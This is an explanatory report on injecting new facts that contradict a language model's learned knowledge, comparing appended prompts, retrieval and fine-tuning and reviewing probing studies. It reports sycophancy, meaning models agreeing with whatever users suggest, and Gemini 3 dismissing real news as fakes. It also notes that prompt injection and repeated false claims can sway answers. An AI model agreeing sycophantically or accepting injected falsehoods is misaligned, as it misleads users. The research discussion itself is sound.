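# Giving language models new facts that contradict what they have learned: prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning compared

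## New facts, old memory and the ways to update a model

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and along the way it picks up facts, such as who holds an office, how a software function works or which theorem applies to a triangle. Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Knowledge injection covers methods that make a model use a fact it did not have before. An operator can put the new fact in the text the model reads, fetch it from an outside store when a question comes in, or train the model on it. Each method can fail when the new fact contradicts what the model has already learned.

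In a much-repeated failure of this kind, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release that the date was 17 November 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it. Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Gemini 3 dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he switched it on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it and accepted the date.

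This is one conversation, known from Karpathy's own account, but a milder form of the problem continued after the launch. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects passages of the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote, with search turned on, before answering questions about current events. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found pages dated 2026 and described them in its reasoning as "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it judged the search results to be almost certainly simulated. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable, so the problem mostly wasted effort.

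### Memory in the weights, text in the prompt

A model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. It has no separate list of facts that an operator could correct. Its parametric memory is whatever it can produce from its weights alone. Researchers often call the answers a model gives consistently from this memory its "beliefs".

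The date when training stops is called the training cutoff. After it, the model's weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also lists a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. The two dates can differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a training cutoff are thinly covered.

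Everything newer has to reach the model as context, the text it can read when it answers. The context includes the question and any supplied facts, and the prompt is the part that a user or software writes. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a context of about 555,000 words. But reading the context does not change the model's weights, so a fact from one conversation is not available in the next unless someone supplies it again.

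A model can be out of date and still sound certain. If thousands of training documents name the same prime minister in the present tense, the model will name that person fluently, and nothing in those documents records when the sentence stopped being true. The model also has no access to today's date unless the context contains it, and Karpathy's experience suggests that even then the date may not override what the model learned in training. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

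Newer models narrow the gap but do not close it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June. Andy Burnham became British prime minister on 20 July, as Scripps News reported in *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister* (2026), so the model's training data could at best have included predictions of the change.

Most chatbots can now search the web, but this helps only when they do it. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 training cutoff about the raid, and it replied that the raid had not happened. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) therefore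 attributes the error more to inconsistent decisions about when to search than to stale training data. The error resembles Gemini's but has a different cause, because Karpathy had shown Gemini several texts that contradicted its memory, while nobody had shown ChatGPT any. Both models got the facts right once they searched for themselves, though Gemini had already rejected the same headlines when Karpathy supplied them.

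### One question and four ways to update

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark that tests reasoning with injected facts. One of its questions is "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" The general-knowledge questions draw on data from September 2025, when Keir Starmer held the office, but a model with older training data has learned that the Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Although Burnham has since replaced Starmer, the questions are dated ("By Sep. 2025"), so the reasoning should still start from Starmer.

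This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer requires chaining two or more facts. Here there are three: who the prime minister is, who that person's spouse is, and where the spouse was born. Each is an atomic fact, a single statement that one step of the solution depends on. A model that answers closed-book, using only its parametric memory, starts from Sunak. It may then reason correctly to the birthplace of Sunak's wife, but the answer is wrong because the first fact is out of date. Answering open-book, with the new facts supplied, should correct the error.

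Appending means adding the new facts to the prompt after the question, for example "The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer." The model's weights still favour Sunak, so the added sentence has to override them each time someone asks the question. If the prompt also contains facts meant for other questions, called distractors, the model has to pick out the relevant fact.

Retrieval stores facts outside the model and fetches those that match the question when the model answers. The question about the spouse is hard for retrieval because it contains neither Starmer's name nor his wife's. A search on its wording may well find who the prime minister is but miss where his wife was born, unless the system first identifies the prime minister and then searches again. The system adds whatever it fetches to the context, but the model may still answer from memory instead, as it may with an appended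 sentence.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, for instance on sentences and question-answer pairs that name Starmer. If it works, the model answers correctly when the prompt contains only the question. Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Synthetic document fine-tuning changes the training material to many machine-written documents, perhaps mock news reports and encyclopedia entries, that all assume Starmer is prime minister. People who use it hope this variety will help the model recall the fact in many contexts.

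Model editing also alters weights, but it uses an algorithm to select certain weights and compute a change meant to replace one stored fact, so that the model names Starmer instead of Sunak as the UK prime minister. The edit should leave related facts unchanged, such as Sunak having been prime minister in 2023, but this is hard to guarantee. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, lists unintended changes to other knowledge and the loss of rarely mentioned facts among the known side effects, and adds that identifying which knowledge to edit is a task in itself.

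### Four situations that studies often merge

Whether an update meets resistance depends on what was in the model's memory beforehand, and experiments do not always keep the possibilities apart.

The model may hold a contrary belief. For example, it may output "Sunak" however it is asked who the prime minister is, when a supplied text names Starmer. Feng and colleagues use the term "knowledge conflict" only for a clash between what a model has stored and an update from outside, and this report uses it the same way from here on. What follows is mainly about correcting contrary beliefs.

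Or the model may have no belief at all. It may know a good deal about Starmer as a politician and nothing about where his wife was born, in which case it guesses, and a different guess comes out each time. Supplying the birthplace fills a gap and there is nothing to overcome. One question can easily involve both situations, with a contrary belief about the office and a blank about the birthplace. TRACK does not separate them. It counts a fact as unknown to a model whenever the correct answer is not the most frequent of ten sampled responses. A model that says Sunak ten times and a model that names a different wrong person each time both fall under "unknown", and the benchmark treats the correct fact as a conflict for both. Part of what it measures may therefore be the easier job of filling blanks. (How to measure belief more finely is a question of its own.)

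A model's memory can also be inconsistent. Training data that spans a change of government describes both Sunak and Starmer as the current British prime minister, and the model may name either one depending on how the question is worded. Researchers call this an intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) attributes it to noise and bias in training data, the limits of model editing and randomness in how models generate text. To create such conflicts, the researchers invented 1,000 people, wrote two biographies of each that differed in only one detail, such as the person's university, and trained language models on both versions. GPT-2 XL, an older model, moved towards a confident answer through most of its layers, much like a comparison model trained on only one version. In the last few layers its uncertainty rose again, while the comparison model continued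 to settle. The conflict came from training alone, not from text supplied in the prompt. Because a model's answers can vary in this way, a single correct answer before or after an update doesn't show that the model held the fact beforehand or that the update worked.

Finally, two supplied texts can disagree. A retrieval system might return an article from 2025 that names Starmer and another from August 2026 that names Burnham, and the model's memory may match one or neither. The model needs a way to judge the texts against each other, mostly by their dates and sources. A method that makes it defer to its context doesn't help, because the context contains both claims.

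### Repeating a fact and using it

If the operator appends the sentence about Starmer and asks who the prime minister is, the model can answer by copying. This is recall, and it shows that the model has read the sentence. Propagation means using a new fact as a premise in further reasoning. The question about the spouse's birthplace requires propagation because the appended sentence contains no part of the answer. Feng and colleagues draw the same distinction, and say that a test measures recall if the injected fact is itself the final answer.

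The difference matters because an update can pass the easy test and fail the hard one. A model might start its reasoning with Starmer's name and still answer with the birthplace of Sunak's wife, an association reinforced by its training. Or it might use Starmer correctly but get his family wrong, because it lacks the facts or reasons badly. Asking only who the prime minister is would not reveal either error.

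A correct final answer can also hide a failure to use the new fact. Feng and colleagues point out that a model may reason from a former US president and still give the right birthplace for the current president's spouse, because both spouses come from the same place. A grader who looks only at the answer would count the update as successful. To catch this, the grader has to read the reasoning and check that it uses the new fact, or ask several questions whose answers differ under the old and new beliefs.

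### When the supplied text is wrong

Neither always trusting memory nor always following the prompt works in every case. If a model always trusted its memory, correction would be impossible and its knowledge would stop at the year of its training data. Always following the prompt may be good enough for an operator who has checked every fact, but supplied text also goes out of date. For example, a store filled in September 2025 lists Starmer as the current prime minister. If it is connected to a model with training data from late 2026, it will contradict a correct memory, and a model that always follows the prompt will give the wrong answer.

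Some supplied text is also deliberately false. Feng and colleagues warn that models which do well on their benchmark could be more exposed to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions or false claims in the material a model reads. Gemini's suspicion was less absurd than it sounds, because a forged news article can look identical to a real one in the context, and a user who insists that the model has the year wrong could be telling the truth or trying to trick it. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist such attacks, which is a plausible guess.

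New text should override a model's memory more easily for facts that change than for facts that don't, but models seem to show the opposite pattern. Augenstein describes experiments by her research group with static facts (which never change), temporal facts (which change over time) and disputable facts (which depend on the viewpoint). Altered text about static facts influenced the models more than altered text about facts that change often. The identity of a prime minister is a temporal fact, so context has less influence on the model's answer even though this kind of fact is the most likely to need correction.

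Models also don't follow a single rule when their memory conflicts with the evidence. In another study from the same group, they often followed the evidence when checking claims but relied more on memory for common-sense questions. The group also found that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject what they read. In evidence gathered for real claims, sharp conflicts and outright rejection were both rare. Gemini's behaviour in November 2025 was therefore probably an extreme case, and models may reject evidence less often in ordinary use than tests with invented conflicts suggest.

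Augenstein considers the question of when supplied text should override memory still underexplored. Feng and colleagues set it aside for their benchmark and supply only facts that they have checked, arguing that a model must be able to use trustworthy information before it can learn to judge what is trustworthy. This is a reasonable order of work, but because every supplied fact is true, a model that accepts everything it reads loses no points for doing so.

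## Finding out what the model already believes

A correct answer after an update proves little if the model would have given it anyway. An operator therefore needs to test what the model answers closed-book, without any supplied text, before giving it new facts. Researchers call this probing. They break the task into atomic facts, turn each into a question, sample several answers and compare them with the correct one.

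Feng and colleagues probe every model this way before testing it on TRACK. The benchmark has 500 questions each in WIKI (general knowledge), CODE (programming with outside software libraries) and MATH. Each question depends on about four atomic facts in WIKI and CODE, and about five in MATH. In WIKI, a template turns a statement about who is married to whom into a question about the spouse. In CODE, the model gets a description of a task and must give the function call that performs it. In MATH, it must give a single step, such as the operation that removes a variable from two equations.

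The model answers each probe ten times. To limit how much the answers vary, the temperature is set to 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and top-p is set to 0.7, which keeps only the most likely words that together hold 70% of the probability. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judges which answers match the reference. Feng and colleagues call the share of correct answers the model's knowledge confidence. A fact counts as known if the correct answer is the most common one, even if tied.

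This confidence is mostly close to 1 for known facts and leans towards 0 for unknown ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that models are rarely uncertain, and that they either know a fact or are clearly aware that they don't. The claim about awareness goes too far, because a model that names Sunak ten times also has a confidence of 0, and nothing in its answers suggests it is aware that it doesn't know the fact.

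Some of the clustering also comes from the method. An unknown fact cannot have a confidence above 0.4, because no wrong answer can outnumber five correct ones out of ten. The sampling settings also make the answers more uniform. If a model favours Sunak over Starmer by 65 to 35, the temperature sharpens this to about 71 to 29, top-p then discards Starmer, and all ten answers name Sunak.

### Ten answers, three patterns

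In an invented example, Ana Ruiz is the chief executive of a ferry company. One model, asked ten times who runs the company, answers "Peter Lund" every time, perhaps because Lund had the job before. A second model gives ten different wrong names. TRACK labels the fact unknown for both models, as in the Sunak example, although only the first seems to hold a contrary belief.

A third model answers Ruiz four times, Lund three times and Maria Voss three times. Ruiz, the correct answer, is the most frequent, so the fact counts as known and Feng and colleagues would not supply it for that question. Yet the model is wrong six times out of ten. A model that guessed evenly among these three names would pass the test about 39% of the time.

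The way TRACK groups answers makes the rule even more lenient. The judge merges all correct answers, however the model words them, but merges wrong answers only if their text is identical, so "Peter Lund", "Lund" and "Mr Lund" count as three separate answers. If the correct answer is Ruiz, three votes for it could tie for first place against seven votes for Lund split across those spellings, and a tie is enough for the fact to count as known. The effect is probably largest in MATH, where the answers are whole sentences and one correct answer can tie with nine wrong ones that are all worded differently.

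### Measuring the spread of answers

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers scatter in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a cluster, the simplest version of the measure is

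H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all clusters. With natural logarithms, ten votes for Lund give 0, ten different names give 2.30 and the 4-3-3 split gives 1.09. The measure thus separates the contrary belief from the blank, and different spellings of one name no longer matter.

But ten correct answers also give an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data, which contrary beliefs usually are. It works fairly well on the arbitrary errors they built it to detect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.69.

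Finding out what a model believes requires measuring both the share of sampled answers that are correct and how much the answers vary, which is their entropy. If no sampled answer is correct and the entropy is 0, *FAITH* (2026) classifies the model as lacking the right answer but consistently giving the same wrong one. It also gives a reason for using at least six samples. A model that answers correctly half the time would get all six wrong less than 2% of the time.

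Entropy can also fail to distinguish a model with two leading answers from a model with one. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model's answers split 45%, 45% and 10%, and another's split 60%, 20% and 20%. The two entropies are almost equal. Augenstein's group faces a similar difficulty in using semantic entropy to measure conflict within a model's memory, because ignorance raises it too.

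Xiao and colleagues instead use statistical tests to sort a model's knowledge of a question into five types: consistently correct, consistently wrong, divided between answers that include the correct one, divided between wrong answers, and absent. Their tests could not distinguish the 4-3-3 split from random guessing, so Xiao and colleagues would classify the knowledge as absent. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) uses a simpler scale on which 40% correct means "confused". TRACK's label for the same ten answers, "known", is the most generous of these labels.

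The distinction affects how to make the correction. When Xiao and colleagues supplied supporting text, a carefully constrained summary of it helped with every type except consistently wrong beliefs. For those, adding details of the source and an instruction to trust credible text over memory helped more. An operator who knows only that a fact is "unknown" cannot choose between the two methods.

### When the prompt demands a guess

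TRACK's WIKI probe requires the model to make an educated guess and always name an entity. The CODE probe likewise requires a function call, while the MATH probe has no such instruction. A model that knows nothing about the ferry company must still produce a name. If one name is slightly more plausible to it than the rest, it may produce that name ten times, which makes its guess indistinguishable from a belief.

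Whether a prompt allows "I don't know" can greatly change how certain a model appears. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions never produced a correct answer or any expression of doubt. Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" cut this to 4%, and the share of questions with at least one admission of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Because a single uncertain reply was enough to count, these figures exaggerate how often the models would decline consistently. Even so, many answers that look firm when the prompt asks only for an answer are probably guesses.

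Feng and colleagues required the model to answer because a refusal would count as unknown anyway. But someone looking for contrary beliefs should run the probe again and let the model decline.

### How many questions expose a gap

Feng and colleagues report how many of the 500 questions in each part contain at least one fact unknown to the model. They give one count for GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, which they treat as having the same knowledge.

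| Model | WIKI | CODE | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 479 | 317 | 361 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 458 | 246 | 363 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 431 | 225 | 359 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 498 | 262 | 390 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 475 | 452 | 344 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 458 | 327 | 284 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini | 363 | 119 | 221 |

WIKI exposes the most gaps, probably because many of its facts are newer than the models' training data. CODE and MATH draw on older benchmarks that the models may have seen in training. For GPT-4.1-mini, 381 of the 500 CODE questions expose no gap. Feng and colleagues keep these questions so that they can test every model on the same set, and report that dropping them would not change their conclusions.

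Oddly, Qwen-3 4B has 452 gaps in CODE, far more than the smaller 1.7B model. Feng and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is the strictness of the judge, which rejects a call to the right function if the model adds an unrequested option that changes the default behaviour. A model that often adds such options would appear not to know functions that it knows.

TRACK also counts blanks as conflicts, so the counts in the table are better read as an upper limit on the number of questions with a conflict. In WIKI, a contrary belief is more likely about a head coach or chief executive, because the model may have learned the predecessor's name, than about the city where a little-known person died. In MATH, the probe asks for a direct answer without reasoning, so some gaps may be errors in mental arithmetic. A few may be errors in the benchmark, since two models that checked a sample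 of the probes judged about 94% of the reference answers to be correct.

The ten answers to each probe would help separate these cases, but Feng and colleagues report only how many answers were correct, not whether the wrong ones agreed with each other. Until somebody checks this, "questions with a gap" is a more accurate description than "questions with a conflict".

### Asking the model to reject the alternative

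In *Task Matters*, a study of how conflicts affect different tasks, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) set a stricter standard for belief. They start from questions with two or more defensible answers. They show the model one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct, then repeat this with paraphrased prompts, always taking the model's most likely reply. They count a belief only if the model accepts the same answer every time and rejects the alternative.

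The filter requires a rejection because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user suggests. A model that accepts both Lund and Ruiz has shown no belief about either. Sun and colleagues say their filter reduces this problem without removing it, and they treat the beliefs that pass it as a minimum.

The filter and a small later check cut a pool of roughly 13,700 questions to 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. The OLMo2-7B result is hard to interpret, because the filter would remove most questions either for a model with few stable beliefs or for one that answers yes to nearly everything.

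Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the belief either. In one task, Sun and colleagues told the models to answer from their own beliefs and gave them a passage that agreed with those beliefs. Mistral-7B chose the answer it had endorsed only about 63% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 89% of the time. A model's agreement with a suggested answer is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes than an answer it gives unprompted.

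The filter also needs an alternative answer to test, but an operator who wants to teach the model that the answer is Ruiz may not know that it currently believes the answer is Lund. Asking the model open questions can reveal that name. If most of the sampled answers are "Peter Lund", and the model then accepts Lund and rejects Ruiz in several wordings, there is strong evidence that it holds a contrary belief.

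### Facts that the model has but does not produce

TRACK uses one wording for each probe, and another wording may give a different result. Kim and colleagues found that more than 60% of the wrong answers they examined became correct under at least one paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting, none of which added information. According to *HACK* (2025), models were also highly certain of 9% to 43% of their wrong answers to questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model, prompt and measure. So even ten votes for Lund may come from the wording of the question.

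Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storing a fact from recalling it. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. To count the fact as known, they also require the model to answer four questions about it, two in each direction (from the band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band), and to get each one right in most of eight samples. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning before the answer, failed to recall 25–33%.

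These facts never change, so the figures are little evidence about facts that do, such as who is prime minister. But they suggest that some of TRACK's gaps in CODE and MATH are failures of recall, where the supplied fact reminds the model of something it has already learned. Sampling more answers won't always reveal that the model has learned a fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a model can rank the correct answer perfectly by its internal signals and still not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

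### What probing costs

Sampling ten answers for every atomic fact in TRACK means generating about 65,000 answers per model, not counting the judge's work. Xiao and colleagues found that their classification became stable only at 100 samples spread over 20 paraphrases, which would raise the total to about 650,000. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) says that even ten answers per question take too much computation in many practical cases, and proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation, in which a small classifier is trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. This requires access to the model's internals, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that methods that draw several samples still perform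 best on some benchmarks.

Checking what the model believes takes little work for someone correcting a handful of facts. Kim and colleagues found that their labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Asking a question in ten wordings, once with a guess required and once with declining allowed, takes 20 short answers. Checking the most common wrong answer and the correct one with ten yes-or-no wordings each takes another 20.

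## Putting the new facts in the prompt

Once probing has shown which facts a model lacks or has wrong, the easiest correction is to write the right ones into the prompt. This takes no training, and an operator can undo a mistake by deleting a sentence. Whether the model uses an added fact depends on how the operator words it, what else is in the prompt and what the operator instructs the model to do.

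### The append template

Feng and colleagues put the question first, then a request to update, then the facts. With the question about the prime minister's spouse filled in, the user's part of the prompt is:

> Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?
>
> Please update your knowledge with the following facts:
>
> The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer.

A fixed instruction comes before this. It asks the model to reason step by step and to prefer the user's facts wherever they conflict with its own knowledge. It also contains a worked example, in which the user supplies the name of the British head of government and asks who that person is married to. The sample answer takes its first step from the supplied fact and its second from memory, and labels each step with its origin. The example thus demonstrates propagation, and the labels make the reasoning easier to check.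 (It also names Starmer and his wife, so it gives away part of the answer to any question about them.)

TRACK supplies only the facts that probing marked as unknown to the model, so the model has to recall the rest of the chain from memory. This keeps the prompt short but depends on the labels, which are lenient. Feng and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes first failed at a fact the model knew, which was therefore not in the prompt. Supplying every fact the answer needs looks safer, although TRACK does not test this.

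The supplied facts are short sentences without a source or date. A dated sentence, such as "As of September 2025, the UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer", is safer in a prompt that stays in use.

Feng and colleagues report that putting the facts after the question worked better in early experiments than putting them before it. They suggest that the question helps the model pick out the relevant facts. This is plausible because these models process text from left to right, so they can use the question while reading the facts only if it comes first. But Feng and colleagues give no figures, and the order may matter little for simple questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one contrary sentence before a single-fact question, and four of five models gave the answer in that sentence at least 94% of the time, for both obscure and well-known subjects.

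### Swapped names and fluent passages

Two early studies seem to contradict each other on whether models follow such text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer throughout with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

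Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They measured its reliance on memory with the memorisation ratio,

M = m / (m + c),

where m is the share of replies that give the remembered answer and c the share that give the answer in the altered passage. Replies that give some third answer, which were common, drop out. For a model trained on a large set of real user questions, M was 29.5% on questions from its own training set. It also grew with size, from under 15% in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

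However, these models were versions of T5, an older language model, that had been fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage rather than to act as chatbots. Most of the memory that conflicted with the passage came from that fine-tuning. On questions whose answers had not appeared in it, M was only 1.5%. Poor retrieval during training made the problem worse, presumably because the models learned that the passage often didn't help. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, M on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

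In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found much less reliance on memory. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions and write out the background to each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the government's official website. To keep only firm beliefs, Xie and colleagues dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. With only two contrary passages to read, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% on questions about people, places and works, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4.

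The same study best explains the disagreement. Xie and colleagues also gave these models passages with swapped names, and the models often answered from memory instead, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" in a passage about the US capital leaves in a mention of the Washington Monument, so the rest of the text still points to the old answer. Within two model families, the larger model was less likely to accept swapped names than the smaller one, perhaps because it was better at detecting the mismatch.

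How the passage is written therefore matters a great deal. The fluent passages were more coherent, but they also repeated the new answer, gave reasons for it and sometimes included an invented source, so the comparison doesn't show which of these features matters. The passage doesn't have to be long, since Jeripity Venkata got similar results with one sentence.

These high rates come from questions that depend on a single fact. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the memorisation ratio rose from 8.9% to 13.0% for GPT-4 and from 1.7% to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. These multi-step results are more relevant to someone who wants the model to reason with a new fact.

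### When the old answer is also in the prompt

Models follow contrary text much less if something else in the prompt supports what they remember. When Xie and colleagues took prompts with two passages against the remembered answer and added one supporting it, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 30.0% and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 50.3%. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects.

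The order of the two passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. PaLM 2 kept its remembered answer 72% of the time when the contrary passage came first and 39% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, and the order made little difference for GPT-4.

Real documents can mention both the old answer and the new one. Kortukov and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, tested models on realistic documents instead of invented ones. The models corrected their answers more reliably than the artificial tests had suggested. But if a model's wrong remembered answer appeared anywhere in the document, the model was more likely to stick to it. A news report on Starmer's first day in office will almost certainly mention Sunak, whereas the single sentence in the append template does not. Pasting in a whole article may therefore work less well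 than writing one sentence that states the new fact.

Irrelevant text also causes errors. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B one passage supporting its remembered answer, one contradicting it, and one to three unrelated passages. As unrelated passages were added, the share of replies drawn from them rose from 2.6% to 13.1%, while ChatGPT's share stayed near 1%. Jeripity Venkata also cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024), in which unrelated text led models to disregard a learned answer in over 60% of cases. This is a particular risk for multi-hop questions, because a model may need the supplied fact for one step and its memory for the next.

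### Which source the task calls for

The experiments above all treat the answer in the prompt as the one the model should give. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the conflicting facts the same and changed the task. For a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, one passage agrees with the model's belief and names fishing, while a plausible contrary passage names fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. A third kind of passage is deliberately implausible, like the claim that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. Depending on the task, the model must copy the relevant sentence, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both views. In a fifth task, it gets two conflicting passages and must report both answers.

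Conflict barely affected copying, but it lowered scores on every task that required more than copying, including the one with an instruction to use only the passage. On that task, GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its beliefs. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such drop, but their detailed results show drops of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.2 had therefore not overcome the problem, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it was worse than the other models.

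GPT-5.2 had more trouble ignoring a passage. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. Some of these errors are more reasonable than they seem, because the questions had more than one defensible answer and a model that switched to the plausible alternative was often choosing another of them.

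Given two conflicting passages, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7 when the contrary passage was plausible and 66.6 when it wasn't. F1 penalises both missing and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 did no better than a model that always named exactly one of the two correct answers, which would score 66.7. Sun and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B named exactly the two correct answers 1.3% of the time when the contradictions were plausible.

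TRACK's prompts fall between these tasks, because the model has to take one fact from the prompt and may have to remember the rest. An instruction to use only the supplied text suits a prompt that contains every required fact, but here it would forbid the model from using the facts it remembers. TRACK's wording is better for a partial list, because it gives the supplied facts priority only where they conflict with memory.

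Making the instruction more forceful does not reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared wordings from "try to" to "you MUST strictly and exclusively". Averaged over four tasks, Mistral-7B's score rose from 45.7 with the weakest wording to 49.5 with the strongest, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. When Mistral-7B had to follow a plausible contrary passage, it scored slightly lower with the strongest wording than with the neutral one. These results call for some caution because Mistral-7B scored about twice as high on that task in this comparison as in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

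Most models did better when the prompt also explained why the new answer was right. When the task was to follow a plausible passage that contradicted what the model had learned, the explanation raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 42.2% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 70.2% to 85.5%, though OLMo2-7B gained nothing. But Sun and colleagues found that repeating the original passage until it was equally long worked about as well or better. When the models still gave wrong answers, they tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt. If repetition alone can change a model's answer, it will also do so when the repeated claim is false.

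A language model that grades the answers can have the same conflict. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones on 50 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one example, the reference answer was that a toothache can be treated at home. The tested model gave that answer and repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader with outdated knowledge could likewise reject a correct answer about a new prime minister.

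### One attempt to reconcile the results

Jeripity Venkata argues that the studies disagree because they cover three situations. If a model sees one document and nothing has drawn out its own belief, the quality of the document should matter most. If its belief and the document are both in play, the strength of the belief should determine which one it follows. If the instruction names a source, the instruction should override both.

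Jeripity Venkata tested this by giving five models 450 questions about mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, each with a sentence containing a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the model was instructed to use either only the document or its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the supplied sentence.

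| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The evidence that the instruction has an effect is convincing, because the questions and false sentences were the same in both conditions. The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the instruction to use memory also warned that the document might contain errors. That warning may partly explain why GPT-5.5 rarely followed the false sentences here, while GPT-5.2 often followed the text it was given in *Task Matters*. The type of text may also have contributed, because a sentence with a randomly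 chosen director is easier to dismiss than a passage that supports a defensible answer.

Most models were also harder to correct after they had already answered, especially on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 accepted the new answer 94.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.0% for popular ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts.) Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier, within a single message, had almost no effect.

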